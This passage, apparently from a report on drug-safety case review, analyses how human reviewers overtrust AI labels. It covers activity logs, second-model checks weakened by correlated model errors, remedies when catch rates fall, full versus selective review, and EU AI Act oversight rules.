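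More detailed logs may not help much. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot for three everyday tasks. They planted false information in the chatbot's answers and measured how much of it influenced each person's work. People who relied on the chatbot too much tended to paste whole paragraphs without editing them, while more careful people often read the task closely before they began. But only 18 of the 154 behaviour clusters were clearly linked to high or low overreliance. In one task, a long pause before typing to the chatbot, which might look like care, appeared only among people who went on to rely on it too much.

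The work closest to case review comes from an American mental-health company, where ten therapists audit other clinicians' notes against a 13-item checklist. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment*, McLeod, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compared the therapists' audits before and after the company began showing them an AI model's pass-or-fail recommendations. The average review time fell from 8.77 minutes to 8.06. The standard deviation was larger than the average in both periods, so such times are noisy. Pass rates changed little where auditors agreed with the AI less than 90% of the time, but rose or fell a lot where they agreed more often.

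High agreement combined with a change from the reviewer's earlier habits is probably more informative than either alone. It still doesn't show overtrust, because nobody had independently established the right answers. McLeod and colleagues also point out that the AI may have helped auditors find details such as a trauma history recorded in an unexpected part of the note. Sebin and Sebin also propose verification time as an indicator for health care AI, but they acknowledge that nobody has validated their scheme in practice.

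### Choosing which cases to read again

Weak clues can still save a lot of work. Suppose that in 500 of Team A's 10,000 cases, the reviewer accepted the AI's label on a long report within seconds, and that these 500 cases contain 30 of the 60 AI errors the team missed. Re-reading them at four minutes a case would take about 33 hours and find those 30 errors, while re-reading 500 cases chosen at random would find about three.

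Applying the same sample's 6% error rate to all 10,000 cases would give an estimate of 600 missed errors, ten times the real number. If the manager instead assumes that the log has found all the errors, she will miss half of them. She can't detect either mistake from the 500 cases alone, because they contain no information about the other 9,500.

She therefore needs a random sample of the rest:

estimated missed errors = errors found in the flagged group + 9,500 × (errors found in the random sample ÷ size of the random sample)

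If she re-reads 500 of the unflagged cases and finds two errors, the estimate is 30 + 38, or 68. That is close to the true total of 60, but because the sample contained only two errors, the plausible range is about 35 to 167. She also has about a one-in-five chance of finding no errors in the sample, and even then up to about 57 could remain in the unflagged cases. Logs greatly reduce the work of finding errors to correct, but they do little to reduce the work of measuring how many there are.

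The random sample also shows whether the rule works. If quickly accepted cases contain no more errors than the others, the company should drop the rule. Since 470 of the 500 flagged cases were right, a flag is a reason to re-read a case, not evidence that the reviewer did anything wrong.

This kind of targeting finds people who didn't open the relevant information, but it misses those who opened it and failed to notice what it showed. In the life-support experiment, a rule that flagged unopened readings would have identified only 7 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis.

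### A second model that checks the first

A second model can read the case and flag doubtful outputs regardless of what the reviewer did. CIOMS calls the use of AI to help monitor the main system "AI-assisted human oversight" and suggests running an independent model in parallel, either once or continuously. To check seriousness labels, the second model would read the source documents and assign its own label, and a person would re-read every case where the two labels differ.

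How well this works depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model gets 300 of the same 10,000 labels wrong. In the first column below, their errors are independent, while in the second, both models get the same 180 labels wrong.

| | Independent errors | 180 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the models disagree | 582 | 240 |
| First model's errors among those cases | 291 | 120 |
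| First model's errors where both agree | 9 | 180 |
| Agreement between the models | 94.2% | 97.6% |

If the two models' errors are independent, a person who re-reads 582 cases has the chance to correct 97% of the first model's mistakes, but if the models share errors, the check exposes only 40% of those mistakes. Models that share errors still look better on a dashboard because they agree more often and raise fewer flags, so a manager who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will prefer the worse pair.

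AI models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

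More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for models having the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. So if a company buys the two best models on the market to check each other's work, both may miss the same errors.

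A seriousness label has only one wrong answer, so the important figure is how often both models fail on the same case. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure. Among the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, it calculates the share where both give the same wrong answer. This share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four pairs of models. The two columns in the table above correspond to 1.5% and 43%, so both are realistic, at least for exam questions. The same pairs may do better or worse on case reports.

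Adding a third or fourth model doesn't solve the problem. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. But on seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer that was marked wrong, and in six of these the answer key was faulty or more than one option was correct. So if several models unanimously contradict a company's reference standard, someone should recheck it.

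The models' inputs matter as much as their design. In the case of the man with the migraine tablet, any model that used only the narrative would have missed the hospital stay, no matter who built it, so the second model has to read the doctor's form. Training the second model on the company's old confirmed labels can also lead it to repeat the first model's errors, because those labels include mistakes that reviewers accepted. A simpler tool, such as a search for words about hospital admission, may be a better check than a second language model because it makes different mistakes.

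A company can test whether the two models make errors independently by running the second on errors that people have already found in the first one's work. If the second model flags only 12 of 30, its agreement with the first offers little reassurance. The company should run this test before using the second model's labels to score the first. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked an error as correct whenever it would have made the same one.

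### Trusting the second model too

Reviewers who know about the second model may take the absence of a flag as proof that the label is right. Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón (2026), in *When Silence Signals Safety*, describe this risk with software that screens prescriptions for pharmacists. The editorial presents no data, but the prescribing experiment gives it some support. Fewer students opened the reference for the dangerous medicine when a faulty alert system was running than when they had no alerts.

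In the shared-error example, Team A catches 80% of the 300 errors and misses 60 before the second model is added. Suppose that reviewers then catch 95% of the 120 flagged errors and miss 6. They will miss more errors overall than before if they catch fewer than 70% of the 180 unflagged errors. If they stop checking unflagged cases altogether, they will miss 186 errors. If the models' errors were independent, reviewers would miss only about 24 even if they ignored every unflagged case.

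One way to limit the problem is to hide the flags until the reviewer has made her decision, then send the flagged cases to a second reviewer, mixed with some unflagged ones so that he can't infer that something is wrong with a case just because he received it. This takes more work than showing a warning on the first reviewer's screen, but it keeps the two human decisions separate.

### Objections to recording how people work

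Unlike second models, which check the cases, activity logs monitor staff, and reviewers have good reasons to object. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a log tied to an identifiable reviewer is personal data. The company needs a lawful basis for collecting it, must tell staff what it collects and why, and may collect no more than that purpose requires. Replacing names with codes doesn't remove these duties if someone can still match the codes to people. In Germany, if there is a works council, it also has a say before the employer introduces technology that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. Under such rules, logging which attachments a reviewer opened is easier to justify than recording their screen all day.

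Logging can also encourage reviewers to look careful without being careful. A reviewer who knows that quick acceptances attract attention can open the attachment, wait a minute and click "accept". If the company counts edits, she can move a few commas, or change correct labels. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. Many reviewers also have targets for cases per day, which press them to work faster. If managers can criticise them for both speed and slowness, reviewers will learn to work in whatever way produces acceptable numbers.

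The usual proposals for reducing the incentive to game the logs are to report results only for teams and to keep the logs out of appraisals, pay and discipline. Both help, but neither is a complete solution. Colleagues in a team of three can often guess whose figures are unusual, while the average for a team of ten can hide one person who accepts every AI suggestion. A company could address the second problem by showing each reviewer their own figures privately, or by letting a trainer outside their line of management see them. It would have to put the rules for using the logs in writing before collecting any data, because staff are unlikely to believe a promise that managers can withdraw after the first serious mistake.

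Keeping less data helps too. The company can delete individual records after a few months and keep the team totals, which are enough to show a trend. It should judge reviewers' checking mainly by the errors they catch, since a reviewer can't find a planted error just by waiting a minute before clicking "accept".

Team-level logs are also better for finding faults in the software than faults in people. If nine out of ten reviewers never open the third attachment, the most likely explanation is that the screen hides it or the queue leaves no time for it. The company can learn this without identifying individual reviewers.

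## What should change when monitoring finds overtrust?

A team of ten reviewers handles 8,000 cases a month and usually catches 80% of the wrong labels planted in its queue. In June it catches only 60%. Wrong labels from recent months are in the safety database, some of them on cases that the company should already have reported, and more get through every day. The company has to limit the damage first, and can then take a few weeks to work out why the catch rate fell.

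### Going back over old cases

The re-review should cover every case after the last month when the team's results were clearly normal, because a monthly chart can be slow to detect a moderate decline. If that month was March, all 24,000 cases from April onwards are suspect. Perhaps 18,000 of them have a confirmed "non-serious" label. These should be re-reviewed first, because several people have usually looked at each "serious" case by now and any of them could have corrected a wrong label.

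Reading all 18,000 cases at four minutes each would take 1,200 hours. If a fifth of them have long attachments, where reviewers miss the most, reading only those 3,600 would take 240 hours. The company can search them for words about death or hospital admission to decide which to open first. Cases with events that the product information doesn't list should also be read early, because a case that is both serious and unexpected has a 15-day deadline in both the US and the EU. Whoever re-reads the cases should work from the source documents, without seeing the AI's label or narrative.

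The company should also re-read a random 500 of the other 14,400 cases to check that it was safe to leave them alone. If several are serious, it has to widen the search. Even finding no serious cases in the sample is compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.6%, or about 86 missed serious cases. Safety physicians should decide whether they can accept that number before they see the sample.

Every serious case that turns up is a late report, and the company should send it at once. It should also tell the analysts studying the drug, because a few extra hospital admissions can change how a series of cases looks. The company must also remove the wrong labels from the AI's training data.

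### Fuller checking in the meantime

In a similar example from CIOMS, a seriousness algorithm fails to detect seriousness criteria in some cases. People could then review every case it classifies as non-serious until the company understands the problem and deals with it. This full review can continue indefinitely or until performance is back within agreed limits. The company can also retrain the model on recent or difficult examples, or shut it down if the fixes don't work or cost too much.

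CIOMS had a failing model in mind. Overtrust is harder to address because, in this example, people were already reviewing every case. If the company tells the same reviewers to review everything, with the same screen and queue, they will probably make the same decisions.

Fuller checking therefore requires a change in how reviewers work. The simplest change is to hide the AI's label and narrative on every case with a long attachment, so that a reviewer has to read the attachment to enter a label. (If only the "non-serious" labels were hidden, reviewers could infer that any hidden label was "non-serious".) For 1,600 such cases, the reading takes about 107 hours a month. Doing the same for all 8,000 cases would take 533 hours a month, or more than three full-time jobs.

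If overwork caused the lapse, giving the same ten people another 107 hours of reading could make things worse, so the company may need to borrow staff or postpone other work. CIOMS recommends including AI components, particularly those in critical processes, in the business continuity plan. A plan that keeps enough people able to do the work by hand would help with the extra reading as well as in an outage.

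The company should also decide in advance when the extra checking will end. For example, it could end once the team catches at least 38 of 50 new planted errors. A team that has returned to catching 80% of errors will pass this test about 81% of the time, while a team still catching 60% will pass only about 1% of the time. The reviewers have to see the AI's labels during the test, because their results with the labels hidden don't show how well they will catch errors once the labels are visible again.

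### Finding the cause

Sebin and Sebin separate problems in the AI's behaviour from problems in how people use its output and in the capacity of the service around them. Each calls for a different response. A company might restrict the model or return to an earlier version, redesign the workflow and test it again, or add staff. They wrote for health care in general, and nobody has yet tested the scheme prospectively. Adapted to case review, it might look like this:

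| Likely cause | Evidence for it | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Independent checks find more AI errors, or a new kind, after an update | Go back to the old version or limit the new one to cases it handles well |
| Screen design | Most reviewers miss the same facts, but catch them when the attachment opens beside the label | Change the layout |
| Workload | Reviewers miss more on busy days and recover when the queue is shorter | Cut the quota or add staff |
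| Knowledge | A reviewer misses the same seriousness criterion even without an AI label | Teach the criterion |
| Reliance on the label | A reviewer with enough time does well without the label and badly with it | Ask for her judgment first |

The catch rate can also fall because the model has improved. Suppose the old version made 100 errors a month that reviewers could spot in the email and 100 that they could spot only in an attachment. They caught 90% of the email errors and 40% of the attachment errors, or 65% overall, and missed 70. An update then removes 90 of the email errors. The reviewers work exactly as before and now miss only 61 errors, but their catch rate falls to 45%. Retraining them would be the wrong response.

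When the cause isn't obvious, the company can run a short experiment, giving reviewers prepared cases under different conditions, such as with the attachment already open, with a shorter queue, or without the AI's label. Whichever change restores the catch rate is probably the place to start. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, the experiment needs about 82 wrong labels under each condition, or eight or nine per reviewer. The company should also ask the reviewers, who may already know the cause, such as an attachment that takes a minute to load.

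### What the remedies achieve and what they cost

A 2026 randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an on-screen warning. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, with serious errors planted in three of the recommendations. To set expectations, one group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. They also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

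That is encouraging, though the true effect could be small, and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The researchers also planted the errors, and other models may spot planted errors more easily than ones they would have made themselves. Language models often give the same wrong answers, so a real mistake could get a green light.

Warnings can also make people reject good output. When pharmacists saw the AI's confidence, they rejected 5.9% of the correct pills it advised them to accept, compared with 0.8% without the display. If reviewers reacted the same way to 9,700 correct labels, they would wrongly change about 495 more of them. Suppose each change turned a "non-serious" label into "serious", and the company's physicians consider a missed serious case 19 times as bad as a needless "serious" label. The display would have to prevent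 about 26 missed serious cases to justify those changes. Marking only the doubtful labels would be better, if the company has first checked that marked labels are wrong more often than unmarked ones.

**Asking reviewers for their own judgment first** makes it harder for them to accept the AI's label without reading the case. In the radiography study where participants answered before seeing the AI's decision, wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy by only 4.8 points. But people who have already given an answer may ignore good advice. The dermatologists who rated skin lesions before seeing the AI's rating adopted its correct answer in only 10% of the cases they had got wrong. Neither study compared this order with showing the advice first, so the size of the benefit and the harm is uncertain.

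The added time is easier to estimate. For seriousness alone, it is about four minutes a case, the same as for hiding the label, because the reviewer has to read the documents either way. Some of the time the tool was saving came from reviewers not reading documents they were supposed to read, which is a reply to managers who may object that the added time cancels the saving.

Linking each statement in a summary to its source should save time when a reviewer checks for invented facts. If each link takes ten seconds to check, she can check a ten-statement summary in under two minutes. The links don't help with omissions, because a missing fact has no statement to link from. Highlighting the source passages that the summary doesn't use would be more useful for finding omissions, although a long form might have so many that she stops looking at them.

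Explanations have a weaker record. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that in the 457-clinician trial, biased AI lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points with explanations and by over 11 without them. Wu and colleagues add that common methods of explaining a model's output after the fact often increase the user's mental workload and may not match how domain experts reason. In case review, an explanation is most useful when it points to something the reviewer can check. For example, a tool can show the sentence about a hospital admission next to a "serious" label. It can't do the same for a "non-serious" label, because no single sentence can show that a case is non-serious.

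Giving ten reviewers an hour of training on known failures each month takes ten hours, less than a tenth of the time needed to read the long attachments unaided. CIOMS advises teaching staff where a system's limitations mean that a person should review its output. General courses on AI are probably not enough, since a 20-hour course didn't fully protect the 44 physicians who received faulty advice, and the physicians in the traffic-light trial had AI training too. A reviewer needs to hear that this version of the tool tends to drop facts from the last page of follow-up forms. That lesson goes out of date when the company updates the tool, and it may make her too suspicious of correct labels on cases with long forms.

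If workload is the cause, none of this will help much until the workload falls. A reviewer with 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, and with 30 cases she has 16. The four extra minutes are enough to read the attachments, but the company would need between 13 and 14 reviewers instead of ten. The evidence that a lighter workload improves checking is indirect, from the experiments on time pressure and on longer lists of medicines. Reviewers will spend some of the extra time on other work, but it shouldn't in itself make them reject more correct labels.

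### Withholding some of the AI's output

A company can also hide only the AI outputs that are likely to be wrong. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this with emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a hospital in Boston. An "auditor" model estimated which predictions were likely to be wrong or uncertain, and the simulated clinicians decided those cases without seeing the prediction.

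At triage, the AI predicted whether a patient would die during the visit or need intensive care within 24 hours. At discharge, it predicted whether the patient would return within 30 days. Brown and colleagues tested an ordinary model and an artificial one that looked up the right answer 95% of the time. They scored the results by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher risk score than one without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The last column gives the range across three ways of choosing what to withhold:

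| Task and AI | Clinicians alone | AI alone | All output shown | Some withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge, Vanderbilt, ordinary | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston, ordinary | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |
| Triage, Vanderbilt, ordinary | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Vanderbilt, artificial | 0.772 | 0.948 | 0.941 | 0.772–0.842 |

At discharge, where the clinicians were better than the ordinary model, withholding advice helped a lot. At Vanderbilt it raised the score from 0.814 to as much as 0.914, slightly above the 0.905 that clinicians scored without any AI. In Boston the clinicians would have done better with no AI at all. At triage, where the AI was better, withholding hid too much good advice. With the artificial model, even the best version of withholding reduced the score from 0.941 to 0.842, and with the worst version the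 clinicians did no better than they would have alone.

The simulated clinicians also followed fixed rules. They accepted the AI's prediction only when it was more severe than their own assessment. In those cases, they always accepted it for certain patients, such as older ones or those on many medicines, and 20% of the time for the rest. The simulation therefore left out the mistake of following the AI to a milder judgment, as a drug safety reviewer does when she accepts a wrong "non-serious" label.

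Real reviewers would also adapt. Brown and colleagues warn that people who learn that the system hides bad predictions may trust the visible ones more. That could cancel the benefit. Suppose an auditor hides 500 of 10,000 seriousness labels, including half of the 300 wrong ones. Reviewers who accepted 20% of the wrong labels before the change missed 60 errors. If they now mislabel 10% of the 150 cases whose wrong labels are hidden, they miss 15 errors there. If they also start to accept 30% of the 150 wrong labels they can still see, they miss another 45, and the total is 60 again. The company would also have hidden 350 correct labels and spent about 33 hours reading cases without labels.

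Withholding therefore makes most sense for kinds of cases where the company has measured its reviewers against the tool and found that the reviewers do better. For those cases, it may be simpler to turn the tool off.

### The case for reviewing fewer cases

All these remedies assume that a person will keep reviewing every case, which some people in the field think is part of the problem.

They argue that if 99 labels in 100 are right, a reviewer who confirms them all day will stop paying attention, and the company will be paying for a check that isn't happening. The company would do better to leave routine work to the AI, check samples of it, and give experts the hard cases. CIOMS takes from Ball and Dal Pan the principle that experts shouldn't do work that a machine does well, or leave to a machine work that it does badly and they do well.

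In the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's 2025 podcast *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, Niklas Norén, head of research at the Swedish centre and a member of the CIOMS working group, described how reviewers' attention fails. A simple rule for finding duplicates may flag almost every true pair along with masses of false ones. Reviewers who have to go through them all can "grow numb" and miss the real duplicates, which he says has happened. A near-perfect tool differs from his example because it makes so few bad suggestions that reviewers may stop looking for them. This is plausible, but the evidence from other tasks is mixed and nobody has properly tested it on case review.

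Norén also argues that AI's error rate should be compared with that of people in a real workplace, who get hungry, bored and distracted, rather than with that of an ideal human. Some work, such as searching the centre's 42 million reports for duplicates, is already more than people can do themselves.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose a division of labour for clinical trials. The AI would process most non-serious cases on its own and pass to human reviewers any with coding discrepancies, doubts about seriousness or causality, or events it can't interpret. They offer no data, and the scheme depends on the AI correctly identifying non-serious cases. The migraine patient's case would have skipped human review, because the tool signalled no uncertainty about its wrong label.

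### The case for reviewing them all

The opposing argument is that drug safety exists partly to find harms that nobody expects. A model learns from old reports, so it may treat the first signs of a new kind of harm as noise. A sample is also likely to miss a handful of odd cases among thousands. Wu and colleagues point out that benchmarks are hard to build for new drugs because these can cause rare or novel adverse events. A tool can therefore pass every test and still miss the cases that are most important to catch.

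Kjoersvik and Bate (2022), in *Black Swan Events and Intelligent Automation for Routine Safety Surveillance*, take this worry seriously but don't conclude that people must read every case. They worked for the drug companies MSD and GSK, and an industry group supported the work. They argue that many medical surprises arrive in ordinary-looking reports. For example, the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield turned out to cause intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. The reports were unusual mainly because there were more of them than expected, and software trained on ordinary reports should have been able to process them.

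The heart drug practolol is a harder example because it caused a previously unknown syndrome, which reporters described in non-specific terms. A model might well force such unfamiliar reports into the wrong categories. Silicone breast implants present a different problem. Reports of suspected autoimmune-like disorders came late or not at all, and neither people nor software can review reports that haven't been submitted.

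For data like the practolol reports, Kjoersvik and Bate want triggers for human intervention. The model should be able to return "requires human review" instead of always choosing a category. If its performance or the incoming data change by more than a preset amount, people should take over the work until they have examined the problem. The company should also retrain the model after a set time, even if nothing seems wrong.

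These triggers work only if the model or the monitoring detects that something is unusual. Wu and colleagues' language model was most overconfident on the ambiguous causality cases, and in the GSK experiment the less accurate narratives tended to have lower uncertainty. A few missed cases of a new syndrome also wouldn't noticeably change a monthly average. But full review can also miss new kinds of events. Kjoersvik and Bate say it isn't certain that manual processing has always helped to identify them, and a reviewer who accepts labels without opening attachments won't recognise a new syndrome described in one.

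The argument for human review is stronger for causality. Wu and colleagues, who favour automating many routine steps, want experts to keep making this judgment. In the Uppsala Monitoring Centre interview, Norén says it is hard to validate a system for this task if even the leading experts can't agree on the answer. That difficulty would remain however capable the models became. It also undermines sampling, because reviewers would have no settled answers to compare with the AI's.

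### What would decide it for a given task

The two sides disagree less in practice than in principle. Wu and colleagues insist that final decisions remain under human oversight, but that doesn't require a person to read every duplicate pair. CIOMS would let companies reduce checks gradually as they gain confidence in a tool, with written criteria for when to reduce checks and when to tighten them again. After any change to the system, people should concentrate on the cases the change affects. If no person is in or on the loop in any part of the process, the company has to justify that with a risk assessment.

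For tasks with a clear right answer, a company can measure what it needs to choose between checking every case briefly and checking fewer cases carefully. Suppose 10,000 cases contain 300 wrong labels, and 200 of those are in the 2,000 cases with long attachments. Reviewers who spend a minute on every case need 167 hours, and if they catch 60% of the errors, they miss 120. In the same time, they could spend four minutes on each case with a long attachment and on 500 others chosen at random. If they catch 90% of the errors in the cases they read, they miss about 114 overall, which is nearly the same.

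If the cases with long attachments contain only half of the 300 errors, however, selective review misses about 157. Full review is clearly better in that case, unless its reviewers have come to catch fewer than about 48% of the errors. Before a company stops reviewing every case, it therefore needs to know what share of the errors its selection would include and how many its reviewers catch under each arrangement.

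The company could compare full and selective review by randomly assigning cases to each, with the same staff hours for both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between missing 40% and 30% of wrong labels, it would need about 360 wrong labels in each group. At a 3% error rate, that means 24,000 cases in total, or three months' work for the ten reviewers. The company would also have to re-read the cases blind to find the errors, which would take another 1,600 hours. Prepared cases would save most of that reading, but they contain only the kinds of error the company has already thought of.

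To test how well selective review catches novel harms, the company could take the early reports of a reaction that nobody expected at the time, remove anything written with hindsight, and put them through both selective and full review in their original order. If selective review sends those reports to an expert about as early as full review does, novelty becomes a much weaker argument for full review of that task. One or two historical examples wouldn't be enough, and a language model may have been trained on accounts of the famous ones.

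A company also needs more evidence than a few good months before it reduces the checks. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 accepted "non-serious" labels is wrong, it has to recheck about 3,000 of them and find no errors, which takes 200 hours. It shouldn't rely on a falling override rate, because overrides also fall when reviewers stop checking. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 may be too high if the missed cases include deaths.

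Some mistakes within a single task can do more harm than others. Norén points out that a missed duplicate mostly wastes an analyst's time, while wrongly removing an important report could delay or hide a signal. Kjoersvik and Bate describe how a duplicate detector might cause this by treating a sudden cluster of similar reports as copies of one case. A company could let software search for duplicates unaided but have a person check any report before removing it from the analysis. Similarly, it could check a sample of the "serious" labels but have someone read every long attachment to a report labeled "non-serious".

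## Do regulators require the reviewers themselves to be monitored?

No drug safety law or official guidance appears to directly require a company to measure how many wrong AI outputs its reviewers accept, and none seems to set a maximum. EU law does require companies to check the quality of their case processing, whether or not they use AI. The clearest requirement to monitor the person who works with an AI model is in a draft document about drug factories.

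These documents differ in legal force. A regulator can penalise a company for breaking a binding law. Official guidance describes how the regulator expects companies to comply, but a company can usually use another approach if it can justify doing so. A draft can still change, and guidance from a body such as CIOMS is voluntary.

### What drug safety law already requires

Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012, a company that sells medicines in the EU must have a quality system for pharmacovigilance and enough trained staff. People who aren't responsible for the work must audit the system at regular intervals to check whether it is effective. Companies may also use performance indicators, which could include their reviewers' catch rate, but the regulation doesn't require them to measure it.

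The EU's good pharmacovigilance practice (GVP) guidance is more detailed on individual cases. Companies should compare stored data with the original reports and check data entry, either systematically or on random samples. They should also confirm that staff can use the coding dictionary properly. These checks apply equally to reviewers who accept AI outputs and those who enter all the data themselves.

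A company could follow all of this and still miss overtrust. GVP doesn't require the second check to be blind, so the quality team may see the AI's label and the first reviewer's decision. When the team finds a wrong label, it may record a data error without noting that the AI produced the label and a person accepted it. And if the tool is accurate, an ordinary quality sample will contain very few AI errors.

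US rules require companies to have written procedures for receiving, evaluating and reporting adverse events, but they don't require any test of the people who evaluate them. Companies in the UK follow an adapted version of GVP. The UK regulator, the MHRA, doesn't seem to have issued separate guidance on AI in case processing. In 2021 it published machine learning principles with FDA and Health Canada that emphasise the performance of the human and the AI together over that of the model alone, but those principles cover medical devices.

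No regulator seems to have published an inspection finding about safety reviewers who overtrusted AI, but this is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. In the case of the man with the migraine tablet, an inspector would see a missed 15-day deadline and a wrong label that a reviewer had confirmed. Missing the deadline is a breach whoever chose the label, so the inspector could write up the finding without asking about the AI. If the company hadn't kept the tool's original output, the inspector couldn't trace the mistake to the tool.

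### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law and names automation bias. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the organisations that develop or supply a high-risk AI system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Providers must enable the people who oversee it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output too much. All of these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article does not set an error rate or explicitly require anyone to test the overseers.

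When an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act doesn't require this second check for other high-risk systems.

Article 14 may not apply to a given pharmacovigilance tool, because it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement among these uses. A system can also be high-risk through the product laws listed in Annex I, which cover products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) explain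 that this route covers AI systems that are such products or serve as their safety components.

Annex III does not list the processing of adverse event reports as a use, and Annex I does not list EU medicines law, so a tool that only codes events or labels seriousness for a drug company is probably outside Article 14. This is an inference from the lists, and the answer could change if the software had another purpose, such as advising doctors on how to treat the patient, which might make it a medical device. The Commission published its wider *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026 to help companies with such questions.

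The Act may be more likely to cover a tool that monitors the reviewers. Annex III includes AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. An ordinary control chart is unlikely to count as AI, but a model that scores each reviewer's carelessness from activity logs could well be high-risk. If so, anyone acting on its scores would need to remain aware of automation bias.

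Article 14 was due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

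Article 4 of the Act does apply to ordinary pharmacovigilance tools, because it isn't limited to high-risk systems. It concerns AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. The original version, which CIOMS describes, required organisations to ensure that their staff had enough of this knowledge. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development, and the European Union has added that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. A company could therefore meet this duty by giving its reviewers a suitable course on automation bias, even if they went on to miss most of the AI's errors.

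### Being aware of a bias and catching errors

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat Article 14 as a duty to notify. A provider would then tell reviewers in a paragraph of the user manual that automation bias exists, and consider its duty met.

They argue for a stricter reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider can't know whether oversight is effective if it never checks whether its warnings work. The experiments support their concern. Even a 20-hour course on AI didn't fully protect physicians from bad advice, so a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still not open the attachment.

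Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act puts the duty in the wrong place. Article 14 addresses the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions. But automation bias also depends on workload and training, which the deployer (the organisation using the system) controls. For example, a software vendor can't reduce a drug company's quota of 40 cases a day. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together, so that deployers share the duty to the extent that they control the causes of the bias.

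The Act also mentions only overtrust, although people sometimes distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. A provider worried about Article 14 could design its system to encourage overrides. In drug safety, reviewers would then change more correct labels to wrong ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they would rather see people make mistakes than hand decisions to machines.

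Automation bias is also hard to prove. A single wrong decision is rarely enough to show that the bias caused it, and re-creating the conditions for an experiment afterwards would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look for signs of inattention in the time stamps. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise calls it a challenge to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias.

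Time stamps alone would be poor evidence. An expert who saw only the logs from the life-support simulation might have concluded that most students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked properly.

It can also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring where a provider treats a selection as unfair if women's success rate is below 80% of men's. If an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, the ratio is 75%. The employer may still judge the process fair, and discrimination law may use a different test.

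These objections are weaker for seriousness labels than for hiring, because seriousness usually depends on a recorded fact. A company that plants errors throughout the year also has many decisions to examine before anything goes wrong, so it doesn't have to infer a reviewer's state of mind from one case. The objections still mostly apply to causality.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement might be the gold standard, but they doubt that standard-setters would impose that burden on all high-risk systems. Testing can take little work for a single task, as with the monthly test cases described earlier.

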